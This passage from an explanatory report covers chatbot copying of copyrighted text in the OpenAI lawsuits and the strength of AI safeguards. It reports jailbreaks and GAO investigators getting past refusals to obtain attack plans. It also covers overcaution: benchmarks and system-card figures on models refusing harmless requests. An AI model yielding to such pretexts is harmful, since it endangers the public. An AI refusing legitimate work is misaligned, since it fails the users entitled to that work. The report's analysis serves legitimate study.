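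OpenAI chose what to put in its brief, but misstating the other side's expert evidence to a judge would be risky, and it is reassuring that the two largest counts agree. The figures include only copies of the works in these lawsuits, so they exclude conversations in which someone got the lyrics of a pop song or a chapter by another novelist. The true share of conversations that contain some protected text must be higher. The models at issue are also old, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini.

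A tiny rate can still produce a fair number of copies on a popular service. At 0.00012%, a billion conversations would include about 1,200.

In an earlier filing, *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output. That leaves up to 2,000 that might be relevant, compared with 24 exact copies. The two numbers measure different things, because a conversation can be relevant without copying anything, for example if the user asks for a summary.

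#### Asking for the articles on purpose

OpenAI's expert also ran two tests. He first sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 replies. He then took 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets, and sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to force copying. On average, these recovered 2.3% of an article.

The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the articles are old and obscure. The trade news site PPC Land reports, from OpenAI's brief, that two-thirds of the Times articles at issue date from before 1981. One is a set of sports results from July 1941. If models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, a random sample from such an archive will contain very little that they could reproduce. There are also too few replies to detect copying as rare as it was in the logs. Even if the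 replies were independent, finding no copies in 68,000 would rule out only rates above about 0.004%.

According to OpenAI, experts for The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models the public can't use, and recovered part of fewer than 2.6% of the publishers' articles. On average, they recovered less than 4.4% of each of those articles. OpenAI presents these results as proof that its models regurgitate little text. But the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, nearly all belonging to these three groups, so just under 2.6% could mean as many as 280,000 articles.

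### What the publishers say is missing

The publishers dispute that the 20 million conversations are a fair sample. On 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI over its handling of the evidence. They allege that the company deleted billions of conversations after The Times sued, and continued to delete conversations after the court ordered it on 13 May 2025 to preserve them. They also say OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the sample with other conversations because the originals had been lost to deletion or processing errors.

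OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, after using an AI tool to black out 19 billion items. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of the evidence, called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a more readable version in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts.

The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding other conversations. By June 2023, the company had compiled 78 million, with identifying details removed, for Project Giraffe. Yet it told the court that searching its logs for particular text would require a new and expensive system. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the publishers rely on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier statements. OpenAI later replied that the 78 million conversations had been available for inspection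 since April 2025. It has defended deleting chats on the grounds of user privacy.

Missing conversations bias the rate only if they differ from the ones that were kept. *News orgs win fight to access 20m ChatGPT logs* reports the publishers' claim that they do differ, because people using ChatGPT to get round a paywall would be especially likely to set their chats to delete. The publishers also said OpenAI had destroyed about a third of all conversation data in the month after The Times sued.

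The argument is plausible, but the bias would have to be enormous to make copying common. Suppose that a third of all conversations are missing, and that they contained copied articles 100 times as often as the rest:

(2/3 × 0.00012%) + (1/3 × 0.012%) ≈ 0.004%

That is about one conversation in 25,000, more than 30 times OpenAI's figure. The difference could matter a great deal in a claim for damages, but copying would still be rare.

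The logs from before OpenAI installed its filter are a partial test of whether the filter was hiding a serious problem. If it was, they should contain many more copies than later logs. On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million of these earlier logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

So far, the older logs don't seem to show a higher rate of copying than the 20 million sample. PPC Land reports that the two sides' first expert reports identified 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations, which matches the sample plus the 88 million older logs. Even if all 68 came from the older logs, their rate would be about 0.00008%, lower than OpenAI's figure for the sample. But the publishers had only a short time to search this material and planned further expert work.

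The older logs also can't reveal copying from articles that ChatGPT finds through web search. ChatGPT can now fetch an article before it answers, so it may repeat text it never memorised. The publishers say that the 88 million conversations include none of this copying, and that OpenAI's replacements left too little of it in the 20 million sample. OpenAI says that in more than 96% of the alleged cases of copying by its browsing tool, the tool had received only short snippets from Microsoft's search engine.

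These remain accusations. In March, Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. In their September brief, the publishers said their claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT's output would have to wait for a decision on the July motion. OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in 20 million in a 23 October filing, which PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises.

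### How 95.8% and 0.00012% can both be true

Claude's 95.8% is a share of the words in one book, while OpenAI's 0.00012% is a share of conversations.

A hypothetical chatbot gives 95.8% of a famous novel to anyone who follows the researchers' method. If people do so in 24 of 20 million conversations, and nobody else gets any copied text, 0.00012% of conversations contain a copy.

The real studies differ even more than that, since they involved different companies' models and different kinds of text. Ahmed and colleagues picked books they expected models to know, while the publishers' archives contain many articles that hardly anyone has quoted. The run with Claude recovered roughly 77,000 words, whereas the 24 copies in the ChatGPT sample totalled about 1,000 words at most if none was longer than 43 words. In that case, near-verbatim recall would have been zero for every copy, because it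 ignores passages of fewer than 100 words.

The low rate in the logs also has two possible explanations. Either few people asked for protected text, or ChatGPT rarely supplied it when asked. If one person in 100,000 asks for a protected article and 12% of those who ask get some of it, the overall rate is 0.00012%. The rate is the same if one person in 10,000 asks and 1.2% get some of it, but ChatGPT would then be only a tenth as likely to comply. Nobody has published how many people in the sample asked, so the logs are good evidence that copying was rare but weak evidence that ChatGPT was good at refusing.

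### Manipulated prompts or stored copies?

OpenAI has long argued that The Times got its examples by misusing ChatGPT. The company's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the newspaper went to "elaborate lengths to intentionally manipulate prompts" and that this is not how people actually use ChatGPT. Wang ordered the release of the 20 million conversations partly because they bear on this accusation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*.

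The complaint is fair if the question is how often readers get free articles from ChatGPT. The logs are much better evidence of that than an expert's millions of prompts sent through a special configuration, because readers don't use ChatGPT that way.

It is much weaker if the question is whether the model holds a copy. An elaborate prompt can get a model to output a text, but it can't supply words that the prompt doesn't contain. Luck can't explain a long passage either. Even if a model had a 50% chance of guessing each next word of an article it had never seen, which is generous, its chance of getting 100 words in a row right would be 0.5^100, or about one in 10^30. The chance of success would still be negligible after 250 million tries.

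The results depend heavily on what the tester puts into the prompt. Repeating a paragraph that was pasted into the prompt is not evidence that the model memorized it. If the prompt contains only the opening and the model produces the next page, the model must have memorized that page, unless it looked it up. Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the first sentence or two of a book, and Liu and colleagues removed any phrase that their summaries had given away.

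Short matches are weaker evidence because two writers can easily share a stock phrase or quote the same official statement. Earlier researchers usually required an exact match of about 38 words before calling it memorisation, so the 29-word example from the ChatGPT logs would not qualify.

The manipulation argument also doesn't apply to every model. Gemini and Grok produced most of a novel without a jailbreak, though the researchers did adjust the models' settings and send a long series of requests.

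One side or the other paid for much of this evidence. OpenAI says the publishers and authors withdrew one study in October 2026, after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded the study without disclosing it. OpenAI's own figures come from an expert it hired.

### Copying and infringement

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers sued over song lyrics, and the Regional Court of Munich I ruled in its favour on 11 November 2025. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that the lyrics ChatGPT wrote out and the lyrics memorised inside the model could each be infringing copies. They note that the prompts in that case were simple, unlike jailbreaks such as theirs, so OpenAI couldn't easily blame an elaborate attack. The ruling was under appeal when they published in January 2026.

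Courts elsewhere have taken different approaches. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) compares the Munich decision with an English case in which the picture agency Getty Images sued over an image generator. The English judge held that the model "does not store any of those works" and so was not an infringing copy. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American judge treated regurgitation as a sign of possible harm to the market for the plaintiffs' books and did not ask whether the model's parameters were copies.

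American law also permits some copying without the owner's consent, under a broad exception called fair use. Judges in *Kadrey* and *Bartz v. Anthropic* found that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the authors who sued had not shown in either case that the models would reproduce much of their work. Judge Stein had not yet decided the question for OpenAI on 11 November 2026, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the judge had just accepted briefs from 56 outside groups.

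A verbatim copy may be lawful. *The Great Gatsby* is out of copyright in the United States, so Claude did not infringe copyright there by reproducing 97.5% of it.

Text can also infringe without matching the original word for word. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) explains that the authors suing OpenAI object to ChatGPT's summaries of their books and its outlines for sequels. OpenAI compared these with the summaries of news articles that Stein had already found too different from the originals to infringe. The comparison is open to question, because a news summary mainly repeats facts, which nobody owns, while a summary of a novel repeats characters and a plot that the novelist invented.

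None of the measures in this section would settle that dispute. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, its near-verbatim recall was exactly 0%. But the model wrote a scene in which the novel's characters meet the same pale figures with swords of ice in the same snowy wood.

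## Do safeguards hold better now, and what do they cost?

The strongest commercial chatbots refuse forbidden requests more reliably than they did in 2023 and seem to turn away fewer honest users. For hate speech, the best evidence from outside the companies is still the repeat of the HateBench experiment, in which GPT-4 no longer wrote any. OpenAI and Anthropic also report progress, but they have changed their tests so often that their scores can't be compared as a single series. The companies' strongest new filters are for weapons and hacking, while their newer safeguards against violence depend on watching users more closely.

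### Scores from the system cards

A system card is the safety report a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic's cards include a harmless response rate, the share of clearly forbidden requests that get a harmless reply. Each request is a single message, and the rate is an average across many subjects covered by the company's usage policy.

| Claude model | Tested | Harmless response rate |
|---|---|---|
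| Opus 4 | August 2025 (retest) | about 97% |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 98.76% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 99.78% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 99.2% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 97.84% |

The figures for Opus 4 and 4.1 come from Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the website LessWrong. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview card.

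Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the share of harmful replies fell from about 3% to 0.2%. Some of that drop may reflect changes to the test, because Anthropic added policy areas and replaced some requests after it released Opus 4. By Opus 4.5, so few replies were harmful that the test could hardly register further improvement. Anthropic then introduced harder tests in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6.

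The later fall in harmless replies is just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview gave harmful replies to about 2.2% of requests, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had also added a category on illegal drugs to the test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, drugs were also the main reason that model scored slightly below Opus 5. So the overall rate of harmless replies can fall when refusals of hate speech haven't changed, and can even rise when they have got worse.

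In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, are the closest of the three to propaganda. In an earlier and more directly relevant test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 for violent extremist material under the pretext of creative writing. The model flagged early that the requests were escalating but didn't decline. It also accepted harmless or professional explanations more readily than Opus 4.6 had, and gave more detail once it did. Opus 4.7 was therefore less strict than its predecessor about fictional and scholarly pretexts, which were already the hardest tactics to train against.

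OpenAI also found that its older tests had become too easy. It now relies on Production Benchmarks, which are built from conversations like the difficult ones in its real traffic. It chose cases that its existing models answered poorly, so a low score doesn't mean that a model often fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that scores in different system cards generally aren't comparable, because its policies, graders and data change.

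Comparing models within a single system card is fairer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across its safety evaluations. In tests that combined text with images, Astra did worse only on hate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

OpenAI also tested jailbreaks for violence, biology and hacking. Other models wrote the jailbreaks, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra. Astra refused at high rates, unlike the older models, but the comparison favours Astra because the attacking models had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. In a second, more convincing test, the attacker read each reply and adjusted, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it avoided unsafe help in all n attempts. Astra improved on that measure too, against attackers quite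 different from those in its training. It also resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

All these scores are for the model without ChatGPT's classifiers, so ChatGPT itself should be harder to jailbreak than the scores suggest.

### What outsiders confirm

Outside testers have concentrated on chemistry and biology. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, publishes results for dozens of models in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and its main tests of safeguards cover help with chemical and biological weapons. In Gray Swan's public jailbreaking contest in November 2026, contestants succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

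A new model can also refuse harmful requests less often than earlier ones. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early version with its biological classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused to help with evading biological screening, although earlier models tested the same way had refused (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. The version with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem.

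That is one subject, a dangerous one that outsiders were checking for. The same could happen to refusals of hate speech, where the independent evidence is mainly the HateBench repeat and its two old jailbreaks.

In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated child users were harmful. The share rose to 82% when simple ways round its safeguards were used. OpenAI reports that Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six of the company's tests for users under 18. Both results can be true, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fail by a campaign group's stricter definition of harm. But the doubling suggests that simple tricks still work in some subjects.

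### Why the strongest filters guard against weapons

Anthropic's best-known classifiers are for chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained separate programs to check both the request and the reply. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% with the classifiers. An updated version raised the refusal rate for harmless traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used about 24% more computing power.

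The choice of subject follows from the size of the possible harm. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger protection, as a framework for "catastrophic risks". One correct answer about a pathogen could do far more damage than one racist essay. It could contribute to thousands of deaths, so a company may accept many mistaken refusals to prevent it.

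Hate speech is also harder to filter accurately than instructions for making a nerve agent, which look much the same whoever asks. The same slur may appear in abuse, a court report and a victim's complaint. Because hate speech is rare, even a good classifier would block more harmless text than hateful text. Suppose that three conversations in a thousand contain hate speech, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would block 2,700 hateful ones and 9,970 harmless ones, so nearly four-fifths of those blocked would be harmless.

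In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes extra safeguards for "high-risk, dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes new classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs of hacking. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For violence, OpenAI mainly added a way to combine warning signs from different conversations. Businesses that want a stricter hate filter can build one with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

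Extremism researchers Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, call for safety work and regulation that better match how extremists use these tools in practice. The argument is strong for propaganda, since safeguards built for the worst imaginable event do little about less deadly but more common misuse. It is a weaker argument for copying the weapons classifiers, because of the false alarms.

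### Honest users who get refused

The standard way of testing for over-refusal goes back to *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It contains 250 safe requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 similar requests that a model should refuse. The safe ones include questions about historical atrocities and about violence in fiction or games. Llama 2, which Meta had tuned heavily for safety, fully refused 38% of the safe requests, evidently because it had learned to react to words more than to meaning.

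*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to about 16,000 requests that sound harmful but aren't, in 44 categories. The researchers tested 29 models and found that even the leading ones still refused too many harmless requests. Further training on the paper's examples substantially reduced these refusals without making the models less safe overall, which suggests that part of the problem is a shortage of good training examples.

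Anthropic reports far lower rates. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The mistaken refusals were concentrated in chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Trafficking matters to people who have suffered abuse and to those who help them, and an average over all subjects would hide a high refusal rate for them.

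These rates are much lower than Llama 2's partly because the requests differ. The XSTest researchers wrote theirs to provoke mistaken refusals. A company's set of harmless requests may contain few of the hardest cases, such as a novelist who wants a convincing fascist speech or a moderator who pastes in fifty abusive posts and asks which ones break the rules.

Chatbots also refuse some ordinary questions about current events. In *Whose Safety?*, Isackson (2026) describes how Gemini declined a question in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris after a football match. One case can't establish a rate, but this refusal of an ordinary question about a violent subject is the kind that users of a news archive or a history course would meet.

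The newest models seem to have reduced the problem. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, released in July 2026, had among the lowest over-refusal rates of its recent models while giving harmless replies to most forbidden requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse legitimate ones or lecture the user. Greater caution alone should have increased over-refusal.

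There is still a trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. In its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose what it calls a "temporarily wider safety margin" against hacking jailbreaks while it works on its classifiers' false alarms. This means some honest security researchers are being refused for now so that fewer attackers succeed.

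#### Dialects and reclaimed words

Hate speech classifiers make more mistakes with some groups than with others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common collections of labelled posts were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The human labels in the training data showed a similar pattern. A classifier can learn this bias without any rule about race, from labellers who don't know a dialect and take its friendly insults literally.

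Reclaimed words also cause false flags. At the strict cut-off in the repeat of HateBench, Google's Perspective wrongly flagged nearly six texts about gay people for every hateful one it caught.

A language model used as the classifier can consider more context than these programs, so it may make fewer such errors. It can still learn labellers' prejudices in training, and a company that reports only one accuracy figure for everyone won't notice them.

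### Watching whole conversations

OpenAI now tests its models on conversations involving self-harm and violence in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. The model has to recognise the signs and calm the situation. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a feature it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's different conversations. Astra improved markedly on all of the tests.

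The Tumbler Ridge case seemed to call for this kind of safeguard. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged the user as potentially high risk, so the same question could get an answer on one account and a refusal on another. That is sensible when a user has described plans for violence, but someone flagged by mistake may have no way to tell why the chatbot has become so cautious.

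Anthropic's Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the Claude app's system prompt (its standing instructions) than through the programming interface without one, in both single messages and longer conversations.

#### Bans

An account ban stops a user only until they sign in with another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Companies also ban innocent people. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate is uncertain because many wrongly banned users may never appeal, and those who do appeal are probably more likely than other banned users to have been wrongly banned.

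#### Telling the police

OpenAI seems more willing to contact the police than it was when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker. It made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but nobody outside the company can tell how big the change is without earlier totals.

Anthropic also alerted San Francisco police to a user in August 2026, according to *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post. The user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle. He told a newspaper that he was joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him.

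It's hard to call that referral a mistake. Nobody at Anthropic could have known from the text whether he meant it, and a company that ignored the message would look negligent if he did. But it shows the drawback of a low threshold. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm, and that a low threshold could wrongly flag a novelist working out a murder plot.

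Human review is meant to catch such errors, but it requires employees to read private conversations, most of them written by people who will never hurt anyone. If a company with 800 million weekly users had staff read the chats of one user in 10,000, they would read 80,000 people's chats a week, or about a million people's over a quarter if the users were different each week. Even if 200 of those users were justifiably referred, staff would have read the chats of about 5,000 people with no threat to report for each person with one. People write to chatbots about illness, debts and marriages, so the intrusion is considerable even when the company takes no further action.

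### What the prosecutors proposed

On 3 December 2026, 21 members of Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, including all five of New York City's district attorneys, wrote to AI companies calling for five safeguards. According to ABC News, they accused many companies of failing to stop conversations with "clear red flags" or to alert the police. Their proposals concern guns, so they would affect violent stories and attack planning much more than hate speech.

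The prosecutors propose blocking information that helps people commit gun violence, such as how to modify a gun illegally, buy one without a background check or build an untraceable one. This is the easiest proposal to carry out, because the subjects are narrow and a classifier can look for specific facts. In the Anti-Defamation League's test, downloadable models often gave harmful replies about untraceable guns, which suggests that existing safeguards don't block enough of this information. But a block could also hinder lawyers, reporters and legislators, who need to discuss the same methods, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can ignore the rule.

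A chatbot could switch to a crisis protocol that the user can't undo. An interest in firearms combined with violent or suicidal intent would trigger it, and role-play or a new framing wouldn't end it. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case describe this kind of reframing as a way around a refusal.

Training alone probably couldn't make a model keep crisis restrictions in place. Lu and colleagues found that a model's closeness to its usual assistant character depends mostly on the latest message, so a persuasive new message could shift it again. A separate program would have to record that the crisis had begun and keep the restrictions in force. The main objection is that restrictions triggered by a false alarm would also persist. A thriller writer who mentioned his own hunting rifle might be unable to get them lifted by explaining himself. A company would also have to decide when the protocol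 ends and whether it still applies when the user starts a new conversation.

When people review high-risk conversations about firearms, they can weigh context that software misses and avoid reporting a novelist to the police. But gun owners have reasons to object. In *Could Asking ChatGPT About Guns Put You on Law Enforcement's Radar?*, published on a gun-rights website, Edwards (2026) raises the concern that lawful questions could attract police scrutiny. Review also works only if a company employs enough reviewers, and the Pulitzer Center has described a tiny team at OpenAI that couldn't keep up.

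AI companies should have to refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. OpenAI already refers some cases, but at its own discretion. Under a firm rule, the company would not have decided for itself in the Tumbler Ridge case. District attorneys in New York want these emergency referrals "when warranted", according to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026), but that phrase leaves open which threats warrant one.

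Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far", though she found the danger of mass killings hard to dismiss. A strict duty to report could lead companies to send the police many weak reports, because they would risk more by failing to report than by reporting too much. It might also discourage people with violent thoughts from talking about them. Sending suitable cases to a mental health team would weaken that objection, since many people who need help have committed no crime.

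AI companies should publish their firearm safety policies in one place and keep auditing them. The prosecutors complain that OpenAI's rules prohibit only "weapons development, procurement, or use" and don't specifically mention firearms. Clear rules would let users know what to expect and let outsiders check whether the chatbot follows them. Publishing detailed thresholds could help people stay just below them, so a company might reasonably publish the rule and keep the detection method secret. An audit would also need to count wrongful refusals and referrals, or a company could pass it by flagging everyone who mentions a gun.

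## How much difference does the chatbot make?

No published experiment appears to compare people writing hate speech or manifestos with and without a chatbot. Related evidence suggests that a chatbot helps most when someone writes badly or wants thousands of different posts, and adds little when someone wants one crude insult. If a commercial chatbot refuses, people can also download a model that refuses less, though nobody has published how many do.

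The usual word for this difference is uplift, which Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) uses for the boost in capability that AI gives a user:

uplift = what a person achieves with the chatbot − what the same person would have achieved without it

Jailbreak tests don't measure how much people could produce without a chatbot, which is a lot for all three kinds of forbidden text. Anyone can type a racist insult in seconds, and the Christchurch attacker published his manifesto more than three years before ChatGPT existed. Ahmed and colleagues spent about $120 getting Claude to reproduce a novel that bookshops sell for far less and pirate sites give away, although courts are still deciding how such copying affects the market for books.

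A company can reasonably refuse to write harmful text, such as racist propaganda, even if the user could have written it himself. But a refusal prevents less harm when the chatbot would have made little difference.

### Volume

The clearest example of mass production is one person's use of bots to post on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. Shen and colleagues recount that the bots made 15,000 posts in a day, about 10% of the board's posts that day. The bots ran GPT-4chan, a model trained on 4chan posts, rather than a commercial chatbot.

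A much simpler program could have pasted the same insult 15,000 times, but a language model can word each post differently. This makes the posts harder to filter as duplicates and makes it look as though many people agree.

*Malicious Use of Generative AI*, from the US Government Accountability Office, cites an academic study which found that AI could cut the cost of phishing (sending fraudulent messages to steal information) by more than 95%. At that rate, a criminal could send more than 20 times as many messages for the same money. The saving is probably smaller for hate speech, which takes less skill to write than a convincing phishing message and which plenty of people write for nothing. Flooding a social network also requires accounts that the network hasn't banned, which a chatbot doesn't provide.

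If chatbots had greatly increased the volume of online hate, machine-written posts should make up a noticeable share of it. Nobody seems to have measured that share. The nearest figures come from *Beyond speculation* (2025), which used detection software on social media posts that fact-checkers had examined. The software classified 0.64% of X posts, 1.29% of Facebook posts and 1.5% of Instagram posts as machine-written. The share was 1.36% among posts rated false and 0.76% among posts rated true, but the second figure represents only about six of 786 posts.

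These shares are small, and the real ones could be even smaller, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would report about 1% even if people had written every post. They could also be larger, because detectors miss some machine-written text. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) compared human and machine-written persuasion in six languages and found that openly persuasive machine text could be easier to detect than human text, but that subtle machine-written persuasion consistently made detectors less accurate.

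Disinformation is also a poor proxy for hate speech, because fact-checkers look for checkable claims and slurs don't contain any. The study suggests that machine-written text hadn't taken over disinformation by early 2025, but it is weaker evidence of how much hate speech chatbots write now, because the posts predate the latest models.

### Fluency and translation

Experiments on persuasion generally ask people how much they agree with a statement, show them a text or let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews many of these experiments, concludes that AI-written material influences people at least as much as material from non-experts. Larger models are more persuasive. In one experiment, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they interacted with an AI system and by 9 points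 after they interacted with another person.

Several studies found that AI could match human experts at writing text that people simply read. The same seems to be true of propaganda. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024) describes an experiment in which AI-written and human-written propaganda were about equally persuasive, and infers that a propagandist could use either.

If a chatbot's text is as persuasive as a skilled propagandist's, the propagandist gains speed but little influence per article. Someone who can barely put an argument together gains considerably more, because they could produce work close to an expert's.

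None of these experiments measured how persuasive machine-written hate speech or a killer's manifesto is. They mostly recorded what participants said their opinions were, and a small change in someone's view of a policy is very different from coming to hate a neighbour. Much hate speech also isn't meant to persuade its target. Its author may want to frighten or humiliate people, which even clumsy prose can do.

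A chatbot can also translate propaganda for readers its author couldn't otherwise reach. Baumgartner found the far right doing this with old fascist speeches. But free translation programs existed long before ChatGPT, so a chatbot makes a difference only to the extent that its translations are more accurate or sound more natural.

*Beyond speculation* found the highest proportions of machine-written posts in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%), although English and Spanish had more of these posts in total. Translation could explain the high proportions, but so could a detector that makes more mistakes in Polish and French. Nobody appears to have tested whether translated hate speech reaches or persuades more people when a chatbot does the translating.

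### Tailoring a message to its reader

Unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot can respond to each reader's doubts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations, whereas in studies of static text AI matched experts.

The most relevant experiment used this ability to make people less extreme. *Contextualized Counterspeech* describes how Costello and colleagues had a language model argue with people who believed in conspiracy theories. The effects lasted up to two months. A model instructed to promote a conspiracy theory might have a similarly lasting effect, but it might not, because the debunking model could draw on accurate facts.

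A propagandist also couldn't get this effect just by jailbreaking ChatGPT, because the jailbreak changes only his own conversation. He would have to copy replies to his targets one at a time, or run his own chatbot and persuade people to talk to it. Siegel (2023) warned in *‘RedPilled AI’* that far-right groups might in the future deploy such chatbots, disguised as real users, in forums and chat rooms.

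### Encouraging the writer

Chatbots may also affect the person who asks for the text. When someone writes out violent fantasies, a chatbot may continue the story and invite more, which a notebook can't do. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case allege that ChatGPT did this.

The test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN gives some relevant figures. On average, according to Engadget, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of replies and discouraged violence in 12%. Claude discouraged it in 76% of its own replies, which accounts for most of that 12%. If every chatbot gave the same number of replies, the other nine discouraged violence only about 5% of the time:

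(10 × 12% − 76%) ÷ 9 ≈ 4.9%

Failing to discourage someone is different from encouraging him, and a library book about explosives doesn't discourage its reader either. Judged by whether it discouraged users, Claude may have been better than no chatbot at all, while most of the others only missed a chance to intervene.

CCDH went further and called chatbots a "powerful accelerant for harm", according to GMA Network. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said a user could progress from a vague impulse to a detailed plan "within minutes". Showing that chatbots accelerate harm requires a comparison with people who don't have one. The researchers were also only posing as teenage boys, so they had no violent impulse for the chatbot to strengthen.

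The comparison should also include other people. A lonely extremist without a chatbot may spend his evenings on a forum whose members praise previous killers, and a chatbot that mildly agrees with him might be a better influence. But it could make matters worse for someone who would otherwise have kept his thoughts to himself. Researchers can't ethically assign violent people to use a chatbot or go without one, so the best evidence will probably come from complete chat logs and from what users do afterwards.

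### GAO's test of four chatbots

The argument over a missing comparison became public in November 2026. GAO covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 (in May, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026)) at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. The investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid, and then tried to get a plan from it, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

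All four chatbots produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. Each one at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got round these safeguards every time with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the information sufficient to carry out an attack. The checks also found mistakes about the places involved, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

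Raw Story reported that the companies conceded that people can extract dangerous information from their products, but objected that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have provided the same material. GAO's summary partly supports that objection. It says that the information "wasn't new" and that the chatbots contributed by turning it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

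That claim about uplift may well be right, but "weeks or months" is a judgement about how long the work would take without a chatbot. GAO timed investigators who were using chatbots and had no comparable group working without them. It also cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

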